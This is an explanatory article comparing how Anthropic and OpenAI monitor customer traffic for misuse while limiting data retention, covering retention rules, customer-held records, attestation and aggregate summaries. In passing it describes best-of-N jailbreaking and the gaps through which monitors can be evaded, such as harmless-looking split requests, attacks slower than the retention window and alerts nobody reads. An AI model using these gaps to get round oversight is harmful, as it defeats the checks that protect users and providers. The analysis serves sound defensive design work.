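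## AI services built to monitor without keeping or reading everything

A monitor that scores each message without storing it leaves little for a thief to steal or a court to demand. In early 2026 many businesses had such a service, called zero data retention (ZDR). Under ZDR, an AI company runs its classifiers on a customer's prompts and answers as they pass through, and keeps neither. On 9 June Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its strongest models because it had concluded that a monitor that stores no messages misses some of the most serious misuse.

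Customers objected, and by early September both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced monitors that can review a customer's past requests without OpenAI or Anthropic staff reading them. Most of what is known about these systems comes from the two companies, which have described how the systems are meant to work in more detail than how well they actually work.

### Why Anthropic started keeping everything for 30 days

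Anthropic keeps all prompts to some of its models, and all their answers, for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. This applies even when a business reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The rule covers Claude Mythos 5 (available only to approved partners), Claude Fable 5 (the same underlying model with more safeguards) and their successors. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their chats.

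One of the company's reasons is an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. Suppose a classifier stops 99.5% of the variations and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is then:

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

If the company closed the account after the tenth attempt, the chance would fall to about 5%. It could do this without storing any text, by counting how often the classifier had blocked each account.

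Anthropic's other examples are a better argument for keeping text. The classifier may not block any requests in an espionage or extortion campaign, so there would be no blocked requests to count. The company also says some misuse came from people using logins stolen from its business customers. Each of a thief's requests may look normal on its own and seem strange only when compared with the real user's usual requests.

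By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. But a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A log records each access, and the reviewers cannot alter or suppress its entries. The system deletes the text after 30 days unless a monitor has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get a record of who looked at their data.

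These are sensible restrictions on employees, but they protect less against outsiders. A log of reviewers' access doesn't stop a hacker who copies the storage directly. Automatic deletion limits what the hacker could take to about a month of traffic, plus the flagged conversations. Those are the most sensitive part of the stored data, and Anthropic's page gives no date for deleting them.

Better safeguards for stored data did not solve the problem for many customers. A law firm that has promised not to let other companies store its clients' documents breaks that promise as soon as a provider stores them, even if few people can open the files. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use inside the company.

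### Moving the records to the customer

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which analyses related requests together while the prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. If the automated analysis finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity of the activity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can find the conversation in its own records and choose to show it to OpenAI.

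In another post that week, OpenAI said its systems would discard the text after analysing it and keep only the signals about abuse. The one exception is an image that a classifier flags as possible CSAM. OpenAI keeps the image and a person reviews it, because American law requires the company to report such material.

"Zero data retention" here means that OpenAI retains nothing. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that somebody still has to retain data, because a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing some. In his view, the work of investigating has moved to the customer.

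OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differed less than news coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) suggests. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and that these can include prompts and answers. Customers need its approval for zero data retention (ZDR), and it can withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models after giving written notice. Under one arrangement, it then stores the customer's text in encrypted form and allows human review only if the law requires it. Under another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag.

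Anthropic announced its own alternative at the start of September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed it with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Customers can keep the monitoring records in their own cloud account, under their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

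Anthropic loosened its retention requirement for some customers but did not drop it entirely, despite Willing's headline. It released Fable 5.2 in November under the same default, which stores business customers' prompts for at least 30 days. Anthropic describes ZDR on the Fable models as a temporary option that eligible customers can use for their own internal applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available to them. The company may change or withdraw the option, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic.

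### What "zero" leaves out

Scoring a message and then deleting it protects against more dangers than any other design, because hackers, courts and disloyal employees can't get text that no longer exists. But the customer has to trust the company to delete it, because nobody outside can prove that it kept no copy.

Some features also need storage. Anthropic keeps files that customers upload for repeated use until the customer deletes them, even under a ZDR agreement. Its feature for putting answers in a fixed format stores some data for up to 24 hours. OpenAI's systems may hold encrypted data computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours so that the model can reuse it without processing the same text again. These exceptions are small but could matter to a customer with very sensitive data.

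A company that discards flagged messages knows how many there were, but it can't go back and check how many were flagged by mistake. Customer-held records solve this only if customers tell the company what they find.

### Keys and sealed machines

If a customer holds the encryption keys, a thief who copies the company's disks gets unreadable data. But a monitor can't analyse text it can't read, so a program has to receive the key and decrypt the records. On an ordinary server, an administrator could read the decrypted text from memory while that program runs.

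Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside an area of memory designed to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how the customer can check which program is running there. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code it is running. The company publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program. The customer's software compares the attestation with the fingerprint and sends data only if they match.

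Suppose an approved monitor returns only the words "cyberattack, high", and someone replaces it with a version that copies out whole conversations. The new version has a different fingerprint, so the customer's software would not send it anything. Without attestation, the customer would have to take the company's word that nobody had made the change.

OpenAI is testing confidential computing hardware for running its models. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial with a small group of customers on 25 November. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, argues that monitors can use this hardware too. The August announcement of Private Safety Processing promised that staff would not see customers' content but did not mention confidential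 computing, so the announcement alone gave customers no way to check the software.

Attestation moves much of the trust from the AI company to the chip makers. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected hardware. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so sealed hardware protects less well against whoever runs the data centre than against employees without that access.

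A recent test raises an ambiguous concern about AI providers that run models only in protected hardware. Miller describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which uses only protected hardware. Such providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one in three is more than we would expect. But three is a tiny sample, and a prompt can also leak before it reaches the protected machine.

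Even a perfectly sealed monitor still reports whatever its program tells it to report. Suppose each alert names one of 16 categories and one of four levels of severity, which makes 64 possible alerts. The most information one alert can carry is then:

log₂ 64 = 6 bits

Six bits are too few to hold a conversation, but even one is enough to reveal to a government whether a user has written about a banned religious movement. The list of categories therefore matters as much as the hardware. Adding a category changes the fingerprint if the list is part of the code that the hardware identifies. But if the monitor loads the list from a separate file that the attestation doesn't cover, someone could change the categories without changing the fingerprint.

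### Summaries of large groups

A company can also reduce how much its staff read by showing them only summaries of groups of conversations. An employee might learn that thousands of people want help with job applications, for example, without opening any of their chats. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model notes what each conversation is about, and software groups similar ones. A model then writes a title and short description for each group, under instructions to leave out personal details. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum is needed because one person can have many similar conversations. Another automated check looks for any remaining private details.

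Clio has caught misuse that a classifier judging one chat at a time would miss. It exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also helped Anthropic find cases where its classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers sharing their CVs and *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing combat statistics.

Anthropic removed the spam accounts, so somebody must have been able to trace the pattern back to those accounts. The summaries limit what most employees see, but the conversations still exist, and a few people can trace a summary back to them. The privacy also depends on a model following its instructions, which is a weaker protection than the threshold cryptography in Apple's scanner, where the servers could not open anything until enough photos had matched.

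Clio's minimum group size protects ordinary users well, but it also hides the lone user whom a weapons monitor is meant to find. Clio is much better suited to finding spam networks and a classifier's repeated mistakes. It also needs stored conversations, and when Anthropic introduced it, the company excluded customers with zero-retention agreements.

### Flagged consumer chats

Consumers have gained little from the new designs. Zero data retention never applied to the free and personal versions of ChatGPT, and Private Safety Processing doesn't cover them either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for organisations.

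Anthropic can keep the text of flagged consumer chats for up to two years. If flags arrive at a steady rate, a thief could take about 24 times as many chats from that store as from one that deletes them after 30 days. Anthropic can also keep the classifier's scores for up to seven years, and these reveal less than the text but are harder to dispute. Five years after Anthropic deletes a chat, its records may still show that an account once scored high for child abuse, and nobody can read the chat to check whether the classifier was wrong.

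Users can tell Anthropic not to train its models on their chats. But under the consumer terms it introduced in 2025, the company may still use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, including by training the models its safety staff use.

Anthropic has a good reason for the exception, because a classifier learns most from difficult cases. But most flags for rare dangers are wrong, so much of this text probably comes from innocent people who asked the company not to train on it. Hughes and colleagues found that borderline conversations are also the ones a safety classifier is most likely to reveal. Anthropic trained its weapons classifiers on invented examples, which suggests that it could often avoid using customers' chats, though such examples may not cover everything real users write.

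### One attack under three designs

Suppose a thief steals an access key from an engineer at a manufacturing company and asks an AI model 300 questions over ten days to prepare a break-in. The questions look like an attack only when read together, because each one alone looks like ordinary research. The Next Web gives a similar example.

Assume that one user in a million is an attacker, and that each question is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest engineer. After *n* questions, the odds that this user is an attacker are about:

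(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 2ⁿ

After one question, the odds that the user is a thief are two in a million, which no company would act on. After 20 questions, they are about even. If the monitor keeps no record of earlier questions, its estimate stays at two in a million however many the thief asks.

Real evidence builds up more slowly than this because the questions aren't independent. A security tester hired by the company would ask many of the same questions as a thief. At some point, further questions no longer help tell the two apart, and somebody has to find out who is asking.

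If the service doesn't store the questions it scores, the classifier rates the thief's 300 questions as harmless and the service answers them all. The classifier would stop the thief only if one question was openly dangerous. No employee reads the questions, and if the manufacturer discovers the break-in later, it will have no records to investigate unless it kept its own.

Under Anthropic's June rule, the company keeps customers' text for thirty days, so its automated systems can compare all 300 questions and flag the account. An approved reviewer then reads the questions. The reviewer may recognise preparation for an attack but can't tell from the text whether the manufacturer has hired a tester, so Anthropic would have to ask. This monitoring also requires storing a month of text from every other customer, nearly all of it innocent.

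When the customer holds the records, the automated systems find the same pattern, but the alert goes to the manufacturer's security staff, who can confirm within minutes that the engineer is on holiday and cancel the key. This is probably the best of the three outcomes, as long as somebody is reading the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff that queue. If the alert arrives on a Friday night and nobody opens it until Monday, the thief can use the key all weekend.

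| | Scoring without storage | 30 days at Anthropic | Records held by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor sees | One request at a time | A month of requests | A rolling window of requests |
| What the AI company stores | No text, with small exceptions | All text for 30 days, flagged text for longer | No text; OpenAI gets the category and severity of alerts |
| Who can read flagged text | Nobody at the AI company, except possible CSAM images | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff |
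| What it is likely to miss | Attacks made of harmless-looking parts | Attacks slower than the 30 days | Misuse by the customer itself, and alerts nobody reads |

The third design depends on the customer being honest. If the manufacturer is a front for a criminal group, the alert goes to the criminals and warns them that they have been detected. OpenAI would at least see a severe cyber alert and could close the account, though it would have only two words of evidence. In its announcement, Anthropic says that flags go to the customer but not whether it receives them too. If it doesn't, its only protections against a dishonest customer are the real-time classifiers and its choice of eligible companies. That choice is a reasonable safeguard while the customers are large banks, but it will protect less if Anthropic extends the offer to thousands of small firms.

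When each customer keeps its own records, it may also be harder to connect the activity of someone who works through several companies' accounts. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks a monitor should detect, and Anthropic says its monitoring must compare data across accounts. Neither company explains in its announcement how a monitor would do this with separate records.

### Checks open to outsiders

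Willing suggests questions for customers to ask before signing, such as whether the provider keeps metadata and safety signals, who controls the keys, and which countries' authorities can reach the servers. The answers come from the provider, so customers need some way to check them.

The easiest improvement would be to publish a complete list of the categories that can trigger an alert, with the number of alerts in each and the date of every change. This would help attackers little, because they couldn't tell from a category's name how the classifier recognises it. Anthropic gives only examples of what its new system looks for, such as work towards cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen logins, so customers know the main purposes but not everything that can trigger an alert.

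Code attestation could show whether the company is running the monitor it described. Frequent updates make this difficult, and Tetali counts them among the open problems. A company that learns of a new jailbreak will want to retrain its classifier right away, before any auditor can examine the new version. A permanent public log of every version run would be a workable compromise, because the company couldn't hide a bad version afterwards, although that version could still run for a few days.

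Independent assessors can test what a fingerprint can't show. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. With that access, assessors could send a test conversation through a monitor and look for copies that should not exist. They could also measure how many planted examples of misuse the monitor catches. Neither company's announcement reports that figure.

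Outsiders with no access can plant fake secrets, as Moore did. If someone uses one, it has leaked, but an unused one proves little, because an employee who reads customers' prompts out of curiosity would have no reason to try a planted password.

Notifying users and handling appeals remain difficult. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can't see the conversation behind an alert, so a customer who wants to clear its name may have to hand over the text it wanted to keep private. The notice also goes to the organisation, not to the person who typed the words. When the records move from the AI company's servers to the employer's, the employer decides who may read them, and an employee who asked a chatbot about an illness might prefer that a stranger at Anthropic read the conversation rather than someone at work.
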